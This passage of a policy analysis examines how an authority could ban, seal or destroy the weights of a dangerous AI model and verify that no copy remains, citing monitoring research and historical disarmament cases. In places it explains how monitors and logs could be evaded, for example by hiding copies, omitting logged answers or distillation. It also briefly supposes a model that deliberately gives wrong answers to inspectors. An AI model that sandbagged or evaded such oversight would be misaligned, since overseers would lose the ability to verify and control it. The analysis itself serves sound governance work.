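| External release | Run the model internally, train it further and train others on its answers | Products, contracts with customers and transfers of the weights |
| All running of the model | Keep the files | Every group of chips that could run it |
| Making derivative models | Run the original unchanged | Training runs of any size, and the source of their data |

A ban on external release is the easiest to check. If the developer sells the model openly, an inspector can find out by opening an account, and customers and competitors will notice too. A private arrangement with a few partners, like the one for Mythos 5, is harder to find, so inspectors would need to see the developer's contracts and server records.

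They would also have to check which weights each product uses, since products with different names can share the same weights, as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised customers to trace every indirect route to the suspended models, including internal tools, automated agents and outside platforms that might pass requests on. The authority's order should therefore identify the weights by their hash, and cover altered copies and any service that uses the original or altered weights, directly or indirectly.

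A ban on running the model at all requires inspectors to watch the developer's chips. Inspectors can't just check that the chips are idle, because the developer will still have other models it may lawfully run. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes two broad approaches for a dangerous model. Monitors could look for forbidden kinds of work, such as AI research or the development of biological weapons, or they could verify that the chips run only approved models. Looking for forbidden work means examining what people ask the models to do, which companies and governments will want to keep private. It also doesn't enforce a complete ban, since the banned model could still do harmless work.

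To verify that only approved models are running, inspectors could require the developer to log every request and answer, then rerun a random sample of the requests on the approved models. Suppose that 1% of the logged answers secretly came from the banned model and that a rerun always exposes the substitution. A sample of just 500 answers would have a 0.99^500, or about 0.7%, chance of missing all of them. But a developer that wanted to cheat would leave those answers out of the log, so inspectors would also have to account for all the computing time on the developer's chips and confirm that they knew about every chip.

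A developer banned from running the model at all gets little from keeping the files, except a faster restart if the authority lifts the ban. Sealed custody would prevent the same internal use with fewer places to guard, and would remove the weights from an office where they could be stolen. A ban on all use therefore makes most sense as an emergency order while the authority investigates or arranges for a custodian to take over.

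A ban on derivative models has to cover training runs that the MIRI draft does not. If the developer trained the original weights further, inspectors could compare the old and new weights and would usually find them very similar. If the developer instead trained a separate model on the banned model's answers, which is called distillation, the weights would not show this similarity. Inspectors would have to trace the training data, which is difficult because different models can give very similar answers. It would be easier to record the banned model's answers as it produces them, but that again means monitoring how it is used.

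The developer could also benefit from the model without making a derivative. If the example model finds a way to halve the cost of training, its successor can use the method without containing any of its weights or learning from its answers. Only a ban on running the model would prevent this, but that ban would still let the developer train another model on answers it had already saved. An authority worried about a successor therefore needs to ban both running the model and making derivatives. Together, the two bans would also prevent the developer from repairing the model by further training, which may be how OpenAI got from GPT-6.1 to GPT-6.2.

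### Why running a model is harder to restrain than training it

Barnett, who works at MIRI, explains the difference in terms of hardware. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but afterwards a single cluster of a few chips can run it. A government can find a site with thousands of chips and stop the training there. The example model would run on 16 chips, the most the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored.

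Lowering that limit would help only partly, because the developer could compress the weights from one byte per parameter to half a byte. The model might become slightly worse, but it would shrink to 500 gigabytes and fit in the memory of seven chips. To detect the model running, the authority would have to monitor clusters of seven chips, which universities, hospitals and small companies might own for ordinary reasons.

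Under a moratorium, companies would also lawfully run models much more often than they trained them. Large training runs would be rare and each would need permission, so any large run without it would be suspicious. Running a model would not be suspicious in itself, because companies would still run older models all day. The last resort Barnett describes is to switch the chips off and let inspectors from rival states confirm it, but that would sacrifice the economic benefit of every permitted model to control one.

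Barnett concludes that it would cost far less never to train a catastrophically dangerous model than to contain one afterwards. His definition includes any model that could substantially help to develop a dangerous successor. Once a developer has such a model, he thinks governments should at least monitor what the developer runs and keep watching for leaks of the weights, even if the developer says it has deleted them.

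His conclusion weakens the claim that a deployment ban takes little effort to enforce. The claim holds for a medical model that lost its permit over paperwork, since occasional internal use by the developer would do little harm. If the example model can design pathogens or speed up AI research, the main danger is internal use, which a ban on release doesn't prevent, so the authority would have to monitor small clusters as well. A developer that broke the rules would also keep whatever it gained from the breach.

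## Can destruction be undone?

An authority can lift a deployment ban or unseal weights in custody, but once the developer has erased the weights, the only way to get the model back is to train it again. How much retraining would restore depends on what people wanted the original model for.

Erasure takes away the exact weights, the ability they gave, and the chance to learn more about how the model behaved. A hospital that wanted the example model to read X-rays needs only the ability, so a similar model would do. A tribunal deciding whether the model hid its skills from inspectors needs the exact weights, because a similar model might behave differently. Test results and logs still record some of the behaviour, but nobody can run new tests on the model after the erasure.

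A government that wants to break the moratorium, like the hospital, wants what the model can do and doesn't care whether each weight has its old value. Destruction is therefore more final for people who want to investigate the model than for people who want to misuse it.

### What an exact copy requires

A training run starts from random weights and adjusts them over many steps. At each step, the program uses a batch of data to calculate how far to move each weight to improve the model's predictions, then moves it. Each step starts from the result of the previous one, so a small difference at one step affects every later step.

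To repeat the run exactly, a developer needs the same code and settings, the same data in the same order, and the same random numbers, which a program generates from a starting value called a seed. A developer starting from a checkpoint also needs the resume data. Developers can meet most of these requirements by keeping good records.

Rounding is more of a problem, and can give even a short rerun a different hash. In an example from *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), adding 10^-6 to 10^8 in 32-bit arithmetic and then subtracting 10^8 gives 0, but subtracting first gives 10^-6. A training chip splits long sums among many small processors. The fastest methods add the parts in whatever order the processors finish, and that order changes from run to run. The differences start out tiny, but according to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), two runs of the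 same configuration can end as "meaningfully different models".

### Exact replays so far

*Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) showed that an exact replay can work if the developer prepares for it. The method was meant to remove particular training examples by repeating the training without them, but the first test repeated it with nothing removed. During the original training, the software logged which examples each batch contained, the random seed and the size of the weight changes. A replay from this log reproduced all 2,775,208,960 numbers in the largest model, along with the data needed to resume training. The original and the replay each took about 53 minutes. The log was about 4 megabytes, while a checkpoint was 11 gigabytes.

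The conditions were narrow. Each run continued the training of an existing model on a single chip, and the replay used the same type of chip and the same software. Abdullah X does not claim that the method works on several chips at once, or for a model whose developer kept no such log. Even packing the same examples into different batches gave a smaller model different weights in all four tests.

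Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, dealt with the harder case of many chips. Their company, Gensyn, trained a model of 1.6 billion parameters from scratch on 48 H100s so that anyone can replay any single step on different hardware and get the same result to the last bit. They fixed the order of every sum. They also made the data order independent of the number of chips, because ordinary training software changes it when chips are added or removed. The random numbers needed work too, because the same seed produces different numbers on an Nvidia chip and an Apple chip. The team had to restart the run from checkpoints six times because of engineering problems, and they compared hashes to check that the repeated steps matched the originals.

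This made training about five times as expensive as with ordinary optimised software. The run was also small, using roughly a thousandth of the example run's computation. The team didn't repeat it from beginning to end, and instead proposes that many volunteers each check a few steps.

Most developers would only need to repeat a run on the same kind of machine, which is easier than getting identical results on different kinds. Qiang and colleagues report that adding numbers in a fixed order can slow one part of training by up to 37.9%, but they recovered some of that speed with better scheduling. DeepSeek's engineers wrote in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that they had made their training software deterministic "with minimal performance overhead". So a large developer can probably make its runs repeatable without slowing training too much.

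Finished models usually also go through reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers and learns from a score for each one. An exact replay has to reproduce those answers too. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) describes a way to get identical answers however many chips share the model. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) mentions another team that made this kind of training fully repeatable, and calls exact reproducibility for large models a "tractable engineering problem". That assessment seems fair, though nobody in these works has repeated a whole training run of the example's size.

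A moratorium could outlast the hardware needed to repeat a training run. If the developer made its run repeatable only on H100s with 2026 software, the authority would need working H100s and that software to repeat it in 2040. Gensyn's method should remain usable for longer, but the developer has to pay the extra cost during the first run, before anyone knows whether there will be a dispute.

The training permit could at least require a log like Abdullah X's. Keeping the log after the authority destroys the model adds little danger, because anyone who only wants the model's ability can train a similar model and doesn't need an exact copy. But the log could let a tribunal recover the disputed model itself rather than a similar one.

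### Why a retrained model may behave differently

If the developer retrained the example model from the same code and data, but without an exact replay, the new model would probably be about as good overall as the old one. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports on sets of five 300-million-parameter models that differed only in their random seeds. The models' loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, had a standard deviation of about 0.008. For comparison, OPEN-1B's loss fell from 6.59 to 2.58 during training.

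Particular behaviours can vary much more. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) repeated a one-billion-parameter training run with the same seed and data but without exact arithmetic. The old and new models' patterns of refusing harmful requests had a correlation of 0.844, which is closer to the 0.814 for runs with different seeds than to the 0.985 for two models finished separately from one run.

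Even a short final stage of training can produce different results when repeated. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes several small models that received the same extra training with different random seeds. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed.

This is probably because overall ability is an average over a huge number of predictions, so small differences mostly cancel out. A refusal or a deliberate wrong answer may depend on much finer details of the weights. These models were all small, so the size of the effect in a trillion-parameter model is unknown.

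Losing the original weights matters most when the dispute is about the model's behaviour, because a retrained model may behave differently. Suppose inspectors revoked the exemption because the example model seemed to give wrong answers on purpose, and the developer erased it, retrained it and found that the new model answered correctly. The inspectors could still have been right about the old model. Wrong answers from the new model would support their finding but wouldn't prove what the old one did. A medical model is easier to replace, although whoever approved the first one for hospitals would have to test the second from the beginning.

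### What retraining costs

The table uses the same chip speed and rent as before.

| | Example run | Run 100 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | 3×10^24 FLOP | 3×10^26 FLOP |
| Chip-hours | 2.1 million | 210 million |
| Cost of an ordinary rerun | $4.2 million | $420 million |
| Cost at five times the price, for an exact repeat on different hardware | $21 million | $2.1 billion |
| Time for an ordinary rerun on 10,000 chips | 9 days | 2.4 years |

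The example rerun costs only $2.8 million if the authority let the developer keep checkpoint 13, the last one below the 10^24 limit.

Repeating a training run of 3×10^24 FLOP requires a new exemption as well as money. If the developer wins its appeal, the authority can grant the exemption and pay for the chips. A developer whose exemption lapsed through no fault of its own has no promise of a second run, and the moratorium may allow the use of an existing model while forbidding the training of a replacement.

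The same figures show how much a government would gain by keeping the weights for the day it leaves the agreement. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends that a country give four months' notice before it withdraws. A government with a thousand chips could start training the example model from scratch on the day it gave notice and finish in 87 days, before the notice ran out, so destroying the weights would hardly slow it down. Training the larger model in 87 days would take 100,000 chips, so a government that had secretly kept those weights would have a substantial head start over one that hadn't.

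### When the same ability needs less computation

Researchers keep finding better training methods and better data, so the computation needed for a given ability falls over time. Scher and colleagues expect that by the time a treaty takes effect, models trained at their 10^24 limit will be more capable than models trained at that scale today, potentially much more. Nobody knows how fast the computation needed will fall under a moratorium, so the rates in this table are assumptions.

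| Yearly fall in computation needed | Time until the example model's ability needs 10^24 FLOP | Time until it needs 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 19 months | 8.2 years |
| Threefold | 1 year | 5.2 years |
| Sixfold | 7 months | 3.2 years |

Once an equally able model takes 10^24 FLOP to train, the computing costs $1.4 million and a developer needs only ordinary approval, which the authority can still refuse. At 10^22 FLOP, the developer needs no approval, and an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could finish the run in 18 days. The last column also gives the time until a model as able as the one from the run 100 times larger can be trained with 10^24 FLOP, because that is also a 300-fold fall in the compute required.

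If the example model can design pathogens, destroying it may only delay the danger by a few years. If the resources needed to train such a model fall threefold each year, a small laboratory could train an equally dangerous one after about five years without asking anyone's permission.

The outcome depends on whether the moratorium also restricts research. Finke points out that a limit on computation alone won't stop AI from improving, because better data and algorithms will make up for it. The MIRI draft's restrictions on research are meant to slow this improvement. If they reduced the fall in required compute to 10% a year, reproducing the example model's ability would still take more than 10^24 FLOP after ten years. Destruction would then remove a dangerous ability for much longer, but reversing a mistaken destruction would also keep requiring a lot of compute.

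Cheaper chips lower the cost of retraining but not the FLOP it requires, so they help a developer that is willing to break a FLOP limit but don't help one stay under it.

### Comparing the expected losses

The authority can use a calculation to decide whether to destroy the weights or keep them. Let H be the harm if the weights escape, L the loss if the authority destroys them and a tribunal then overturns the revocation, and K the value of any later permitted use. Assume a 2% chance of escape for each year the weights are kept, and a 10% chance that the tribunal overturns the revocation. Both percentages are guesses. Nobody has kept weights under seal for long enough to measure how often they escape.

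| Treatment | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Immediate destruction | 0.1L |
| Six-month seal, then destruction | about 0.01H |
| Ten years' retention | about 0.18H − K |

The chance of escape is about 1% over six months (1 − 0.98^0.5) and about 18% over ten years (1 − 0.98^10). The first figure assumes the appeal ends within six months, so that a developer who wins gets the model back. An eight-month appeal would need a longer seal, with an expected harm of about 0.013H.

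With these assumptions, the six-month seal is better than immediate destruction if H is less than ten times L. If L includes only the $4.2 million computing cost, the seal is better when H is below $42 million.

Suppose the example model reads X-rays, and its theft would cost the developer $20 million in lost business. Immediate destruction has an expected cost of $420,000 and the six-month seal $200,000, so the seal is better. Ten years' retention has an expected cost of $3.7 million minus K, the value of the later use, so it is the best choice only if K is more than about $3.5 million.

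Now suppose the model can design pathogens, and its escape would do $10 billion of harm. Immediate destruction still costs $420,000, but the six-month seal costs $100 million and ten years' retention costs $1.8 billion minus K. A very large H therefore favours immediate destruction. L is limited to roughly the price of retraining plus the cost of the delay, and the authority can compensate the developer for both, whereas H has no such limit and nobody can compensate people who have died. Even for the run 100 times larger, where L is $420 million, immediate destruction is better once H exceeds about $4.2 billion.

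### Assumptions that change the ranking

The six-month seal is better than immediate destruction if H is below the amount shown in this table. That amount varies widely with the two percentages.

| Yearly chance of escape | 1% chance of reversal | 10% chance of reversal | 30% chance of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 10L | 100L | 300L |
| 2% | 1L | 10L | 30L |
| 10% | 0.2L | 2L | 6L |

Good security and a real chance that the inspectors were wrong both favour sealing the weights. But the risk of escape may be uneven over time, since the weights are most exposed while people are sealing them. If sealing adds a 1% chance of escape, the expected harm from a six-month seal rises from 0.01H to 0.02H, and the value of H above which destruction is the better choice falls from 10L to 5L.

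L can also be much larger than the cost of retraining. The tribunal may need the exact weights to find out whether a developer deceived the inspectors, and an ordinary training rerun won't reproduce them. An exact log of the original run lowers L in that case, because the developer can use it to recreate the weights.

When an exemption lapses, there is no revocation to overturn, so the 0.1L term drops out. The authority then has to compare 0.18H with K, and K may be large because the model is probably finished. The example of smallpox researchers shows how easily people find reasons to believe K is large.

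K also depends on when the moratorium will permit more AI development. Finke found that none of the earlier arms-control and environmental treaties he examined set specific conditions for ending the whole treaty. He suggests a fixed period, after which a new organisation specifies when AI development can safely continue. With a fixed period, the authority would know how long it has to keep the weights before they could become useful. Keeping them for five years costs about 0.10H.

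As the computation needed to match a model falls, so do both H and K. If it kept falling threefold a year for ten years, which is doubtful, matching the example model would cost about $70 of computing. A stolen copy would then give a thief very little, and the stored copy would be worth keeping only for its exact behaviour. If the ability no longer needs approval after 5.2 years, and an escape after that does no extra harm, the expected harm from keeping the weights for ten years is about 0.10H instead of 0.18H. Effective limits on research would keep both H and K high.

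Waiting is worth the risk only if something useful happens in the meantime. In the first six months or so, the authority learns the result of the appeal. Each further year adds roughly 0.02H of risk, so the authority needs a reason to expect at least that much benefit from it, such as a planned test or a date on which the rules may change.

The calculation can also justify too much destruction. Suppose inspectors think there is only a 5% chance that the model can design pathogens. The expected value of H is then $500 million, still far above the $42 million dividing line, so by this calculation the authority should destroy the model on a weak suspicion. An official who wanted to destroy a model could get the same answer by assuming a large enough disaster.

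Testing before destruction is a partial remedy. Keeping the weights for two weeks adds about a 0.08% chance of escape. If the expected loss from an escape (H) is $500 million, the added risk has an expected cost of about $390,000. Destroying the model immediately has a slightly higher expected cost, $420,000, so a short test is about worth it even without counting the value of what the inspectors would learn. If the inspectors were already sure the model was dangerous, the same two weeks would have an expected cost of about $7.7 million.

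All three treatments also assume that the authority controls every copy. If the developer has hidden one, destroying the rest doesn't remove the risk from the hidden copy, but the authority still loses the model it might have needed.

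## Can anyone prove that no copy remains?

Empty folders, shredded drives and a signed certificate don't prove that no copy of the example model remains, because a developer that copied the last checkpoint before erasing the model could show inspectors the same things.

Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of model weights "an unsolved problem", partly because the files are so easy to copy. The weights of the top open models, like those of the example model, take up about 1 terabyte and can be copied like any other file. Ordinary training also produces many copies, because developers run many instances of the weights on different hardware at once and save checkpoints throughout. If the developer trained the example model on 10,000 chips and each group of 200 held a full set of weights, there would be 50 copies in the chips' memory at any moment, in addition to the 40 checkpoints and their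 backups. The copies in memory vanish when the power goes off, but until then somebody could save any of them.

Barnett thinks even tamper-proof logs would not prove that no copy remains, because the weights might still leak through side channels, physical traces of a computation such as a chip's power use. He worries more about the developer than about outside thieves, since the developer could much more easily extract weights from its own secured hardware. Other states might therefore be unable to verify a deletion even if the developer had erased every copy. Monitoring the developer afterwards helps, but a copy may have been taken before the monitoring began.

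Barnett shows that a developer could hide a copy but doesn't estimate how likely that is. He is also writing about models so dangerous that a single surviving copy matters. The developer of the example model could hide a copy just as easily, but if the model only reads X-rays, the authority could tolerate much more doubt.

### What each technique proves

An inspector who watches a technician overwrite a drive and then reads it back has good evidence that it no longer holds the weights. Solid-state drives keep spare blocks that ordinary commands don't reach, so shredding them is safer. Neither method provides evidence about drives the inspector hasn't seen.

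Destroying the only encryption key does more than deleting the known copies, because it also makes forgotten encrypted copies unreadable, such as one on an old backup tape. But a 32-byte key is even easier to copy than the weights. Chips also have to decrypt the weights to train or run the model, so an unencrypted copy may exist somewhere.

A proof of secure erasure tests the device itself. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) explains that most of these proofs fill the device's memory with meaningless data. In the simplest version, the inspector's computer sends a random sequence as large as the device's whole writable memory, and the device must send it back. Random data can't be compressed, so a device that stored the whole sequence had no room left for anything else. Filling the 360 terabytes that held the example's checkpoints and resume data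 would take 100 hours at one gigabyte per second.

The device can pass the test without erasing its memory if another computer helps it answer. Most software-based protocols therefore assume that the device is isolated during the test. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) presents three protocols and proves them secure even when the device has such help, provided that its connection to the other computer is relatively slow. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025) compares methods and finds that only one family, which includes work by Bursuc and colleagues, combines a formal proof, a limit on the attacker's chance of success and a way to work without isolation. Another method in the comparison erases only a small fraction of the memory.

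Even a perfect proof of erasure covers only the device inspected, and the inspector has to know how much memory that device has. A developer with 500 drives could present 499, pass every test and still have a copy on the remaining drive.

Logs can cover the whole run. Linking the entries by hashes, as in a custodian's log, protects them only if an outsider holds the latest hash. Otherwise the developer can rewrite the log and recompute all the hashes. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) describes a similar weakness in a method for checking that a model has forgotten some of its training data: the model's owner has full access to the training logs and can alter particular steps without retraining. Even an intact log doesn't prove that no copy exists, because somebody may have made one without recording it.

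Proofs of machine unlearning can show that a company removed a record from a model's training data, but not that it destroyed every copy of the model. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues, 2022) describes a system in which a company first proves that it trained a model on a particular dataset. When a user asks it to remove a record, the company updates the model, then proves that it ran the agreed procedure correctly and that the record is no longer in the dataset. The proofs are short, and anyone can check them without repeating the computation. The team tested the system on linear regression, logistic regression and simple neural networks, all far smaller than the example model.

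They chose to prove the procedure because training with or without a given record can produce identical weights, so inspecting the model can't show whether the record was used. Abdullah X doesn't claim that weights can show this either. But a proof about the updated model doesn't show what happened to the old one. If the authority ordered the developer to remove the biology data from the example model, the developer could do so, prove it, and still have checkpoint 40 in another folder.

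### Ordinary data and quantum data

Cryptographers make the same point about any digital file. In *Quantum encryption with certified deletion*, Broadbent and Islam (2019) contrast an encrypted file with a letter in a locked safe. A recipient who returns the safe unopened can't read the letter even if he later gets the key, but one who returns an encrypted file may have kept a copy that works just as well. As *Composably secure device-independent encryption with certified deletion* (2020) notes, a deletion certificate for ordinary data can therefore convince the sender only that the recipient has deleted one copy.

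Even a better-designed certificate could not prove that no copy remains. Suppose developer A erases its files, while developer B saves a copy to a hidden drive and then does everything A did. Inspectors get the same answers, hashes and certificates from both, so they cannot tell A from B by testing what they receive. They need other evidence, such as camera footage, a witness or the hidden drive.

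Quantum data doesn't have this problem because nobody can, in general, copy an unknown quantum state, and measuring one disturbs it. Roughly, the sender hides a message in particles prepared in one way, mixes in test particles prepared in another, and keeps secret which are which. To delete the message, the recipient measures every particle in the way that suits the test particles. The results for the test particles match what the sender expects, and the same measurements destroy the message in the other particles, so the recipient can't recover it afterwards, even with the key.

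A quantum deletion certificate doesn't help with the developer's copies, because it would cover only the quantum version of the model. AI chips compute with ordinary numbers, so the example model would have existed as ordinary files for days or weeks before anyone could put it into quantum form.

The method might be more useful to a custodian. The authority could put only the short encryption key into quantum form, and the custodian could later prove that it had given up the key. The scheme in *Semi-Quantum Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (2026) is meant to let someone with an ordinary computer upload encrypted data to a quantum server and later have it erased or get it back. The paper also mentions earlier work that uses certified deletion to detect theft of encrypted data, which a custodian of ordinary files can't reliably do. But the server has to be a quantum computer that can preserve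 the quantum states for as long as the seal lasts.

### Iraq's secret destruction of weapons in 1991

After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles for destruction under international supervision. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) was in charge of the inspections. Iraq declared some of the weapons and secretly destroyed many of the others in the summer of 1991. According to UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events*, Iraq admitted on 19 March 1992 that it had failed to declare 89 ballistic missiles, some chemical weapons and related material, and said it had already destroyed most of them.

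The inspectors then had to use fragments and Iraq's account to work out what it had destroyed. UNSCOM's *Disarmament* (1999) lists what they still couldn't confirm more than seven years later. They had found no remains of about 50 conventional missile warheads. Iraq had provided no inventory to support its claim that it had destroyed over 500 tonnes of missile propellant. It had also destroyed about 500 aerial bombs too thoroughly for anyone to count.

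Iraq's false statements made its true ones harder to believe. It said it had destroyed some missile launchers in July 1991, but aerial photographs from that time showed no such activity at the site. Iraq then changed the date to October. According to an UNSCOM briefing published by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, Iraq had coached its staff for six years to support the false story.

Lieutenant General Hussein Kamel left Iraq in August 1995, and as a result, the inspectors received a large cache of documents showing that Iraq had badly misled them for four years. UNSCOM had to revise its earlier favourable conclusions, most of which had relied on Iraq's word.

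In August 1998, Iraq demanded that the inspectors declare it compliant unless they could show that it still had banned items. They refused, because Iraq controlled the most important evidence. A moratorium authority should probably also put the burden of proof on the developer. But an honest developer that has erased its records along with its weights would struggle to prove that it complied.

Iraq was in roughly that position by 2003. When inspections resumed in November 2002, many questions about its biological weapons were still open, partly for lack of documents, according to *The destruction, removal or rendering harmless of proscribed items and materials* (2003) by UNMOVIC, UNSCOM's successor. In February 2003, Iraq began digging up the remains of the 157 bombs it said it had filled with biological agents and then destroyed. Inspectors had verified 128 of them when they were withdrawn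 in March, just before the American-led invasion.

UNMOVIC's *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006) reports that nobody had found stockpiles of chemical weapons and concludes that Iraq appeared to have destroyed all its bulk biological agents in 1991. So Iraq's central claim was probably true, but Iraq couldn't prove it.

Weights are harder to account for than most weapons. UN inspectors from UNSCOM tried to draw up a material balance for Iraq's weapons, comparing what the country had imported and produced with what it had used, destroyed and kept. Nobody can do this for weights, because copying them uses up no material that inspectors could track.

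Biological seed stock is a closer comparison. A laboratory can grow large amounts of an agent from a single vial, and UNMOVIC thought it virtually impossible to account for everything taken from opened vials. UNMOVIC instead recommended monitoring for future weapons work, which is similar to Barnett's advice about dangerous models.

### Cambridge Analytica's assurance to Facebook

In 2015, Facebook learned that an academic, Aleksandr Kogan, had passed its users' data to Cambridge Analytica. Facebook demanded that both destroy the data and certify that they had, and both certified it. In March 2018, Facebook announced that it had received reports that some of the data still existed, and it suspended Cambridge Analytica. The *New York Times* and the *Observer* published such reports the next day. Cambridge Analytica insisted that it had deleted everything.

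For more than two years, Facebook relied on the word of a company with a commercial reason to keep the data. It hired forensic auditors only after the press reported the story. The FTC's later order required a sworn statement, which makes lying riskier but doesn't help anyone find a hidden copy.

### What an empty search proves

A search that finds nothing can't prove that no copy exists, but it can make one less likely. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the developer has hidden a copy, and that a search would find a hidden copy 60% of the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance that a hidden copy exists falls to about 9%.

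Out of 1,000 such developers, 200 would have a hidden copy. The search would find 120 of those copies and miss 80. It would find nothing at the 800 honest developers, so 80 of the 880 empty searches, or about 9%, would have missed a copy. A second search, independent of the first and just as good, would find 48 of those 80. Both searches would have found nothing at the other 832 developers, and 32 of them, or about 4%, would still have a hidden copy.

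The last column of the table assumes that 30% of hidden copies are somewhere no inspector can look. It also assumes that a single search still finds 60% of all hidden copies, which means it finds about 86% of the copies that inspectors can reach.

| Empty searches | Chance of a hidden copy if the searches are independent | Chance if 30% of hidden copies are out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
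| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 7.0% |
| 4 | 0.6% | 7.0% |

If searches are independent, four that find nothing reduce the chance that a copy remains to below 1%. But if some hidden copies are out of reach, for instance on a drive in somebody's home, the chance never falls below about 7%, however often inspectors search the same data centre. After a search of the drives finds nothing, interviewing the staff is therefore better than searching the drives again.

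The 20% starting estimate is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. If the authority starts at 50%, perhaps because the developer has already lied about something else, the chance that a copy remains is 29% after one empty search and 14% after two.

Destroying the weights can greatly reduce the expected harm even if nobody can prove that no copy remains. In the earlier calculation, the pathogen model's escape would do $10 billion of harm, and keeping the weights for ten years had an expected cost of $1.8 billion. If the authority destroys the known copies and one search finds no others, there might still be a 9% chance that a hidden copy exists. If that copy is as likely to escape as a guarded one, the expected cost is about $165 million. A hidden copy is probably more dangerous than a guarded one, because whoever hid it presumably wants to use it. But even if a hidden copy were certain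 to do the full $10 billion of harm, the expected cost would be about $900 million, half the cost of keeping the weights.

### Hidden copies under the other three options

A custodian can account for the 18 terabytes in its vault, but it can't show that the developer has erased every other copy. An authority that would suspect a hidden copy after ordering destruction should usually suspect one after ordering sealed custody too.

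Research-only access has the same problem, and the operator also has to keep track of the new weights that each training experiment produces.

Under a strict deployment ban, the developer may keep its files, so nobody has to prove they are gone. But a hidden copy on a small unmonitored cluster would defeat the ban, just as it would a destruction order.

A hidden copy is therefore a risk under all four options, and the difficulty of proving destruction isn't in itself a reason to choose custody instead. But the options differ if a copy turns up later. After a destruction order, any copy outside the evidence hold is evidence of a breach. Under a deployment ban, the developer might lawfully have 80 files, including checkpoints and backups, and an inspector who finds another has to work out whether it is allowed.

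Sealed custody makes a stray copy easier to identify, because investigators can compare it with the original even if it has been slightly altered. An authority that destroys the model could get most of this benefit by keeping a few thousand of its trillion weights. These would be too few to run the model, but usually enough to recognise a slightly altered copy.

### Registers, chip monitors and whistleblowers

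Inspectors have a better chance of accounting for every copy if they start keeping track before there is a dispute. The permit could expand the record of checkpoint hashes to include each checkpoint's location, everyone with access, and every later copy or transfer, with entries sent to inspectors immediately. Inspectors would then have the kind of record that Iraq said it had destroyed. UNMOVIC considered documents critical because the physical evidence may be gone. It also noted that biological inspections began four months after the Security Council's resolution, which gave Iraq time to remove much of the evidence. A developer would need much less time, because it could copy its weights in minutes.

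Hardware could make some of the entries automatically. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding processors that issue verifiable "receipts" recording what data AI chips handle and what they do with it. Together, the receipts could show how a trained model came about. Inspectors could compare them with the register to look for missing checkpoints.

If a register reduced the initial chance of a hidden copy from 20% to 5%, one search that found nothing would reduce it further, to about 2%. But Baker and colleagues think states will probably be able to get around monitoring built into chips or attached to them until research on such monitoring has made substantial progress.

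Monitors can also look for signs that someone is using a hidden copy. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used an external coil to measure the current flowing into an AI chip during 23.4 hours of idling, training and inference (running a finished model). A detector fitted only to the permitted work, idling and inference, caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

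This result is promising for catching a developer that secretly resumes the example run. It is less useful against one that only runs a hidden copy, because the detector classifies inference as permitted work. At the same false-alarm rate, a thousand chips would also produce about 114 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to combine or filter the signals. The baseline recording needs supervision too, because Kimpson found that if the operator trains a model while the detector is learning what permitted work looks like, the detector can later miss hidden training.

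Baker and colleagues designed their methods for thousands of chips running for months, but a hidden copy of the example model needs 16 chips. They think whistleblower programmes and interviews could start with relatively little preparation, although the results depend on how many people know about the copy and how loyal they are.

Suppose everyone who knows about a hidden copy has an independent 10% chance of reporting it each year. The chance of at least one report in a year is then 41% if five people know and 88% if 20 do. One employee may be able to copy a file alone, but using the model is likely to involve more people, so reports are more likely to expose a company that uses its copy than one that only stores it.

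In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) recommends encouraging reports of banned research with anonymous channels, asylum that extends to the whistleblower's family, and rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). These measures would also suit hidden weights. The SEC pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid over $2 billion since 2010. At those rates, someone who exposed a hidden copy would get $10–30 million of a $100 million fine.

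Inspectors would need the power to act quickly on a tip. Scher proposes international search warrants, perhaps approved by a judge whom the host country has accepted. The Chemical Weapons Convention already allows short-notice inspections of any site in a member state, and the state can't refuse. No state has ever requested such an inspection, so it's unclear how well one would work against a government determined to hide something.

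### When another model has learned the ability

Even if a developer proved that every copy of the weights was gone, it could still pass the model's abilities on to another model by training it on the original's answers, a process called distillation, if it had saved enough of them before the revocation.

Sixteen chips could produce 25 billion tokens of the model's answers in a year. At roughly four bytes per token, those answers would take up about 100 gigabytes, a tenth of the space of the weights. An inspector searching for the model's hash, or for files that resemble its weights, would not find them.

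In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models through more than 16 million exchanges, collected with about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. At an assumed 1,000 tokens each, that comes to 16 billion tokens, not far below the year's output in the example. Anthropic competes with these companies, and its figures don't show how much ability they gained. But none of them needed Claude's weights, and they would still have had the answers if Anthropic had erased those weights afterwards.

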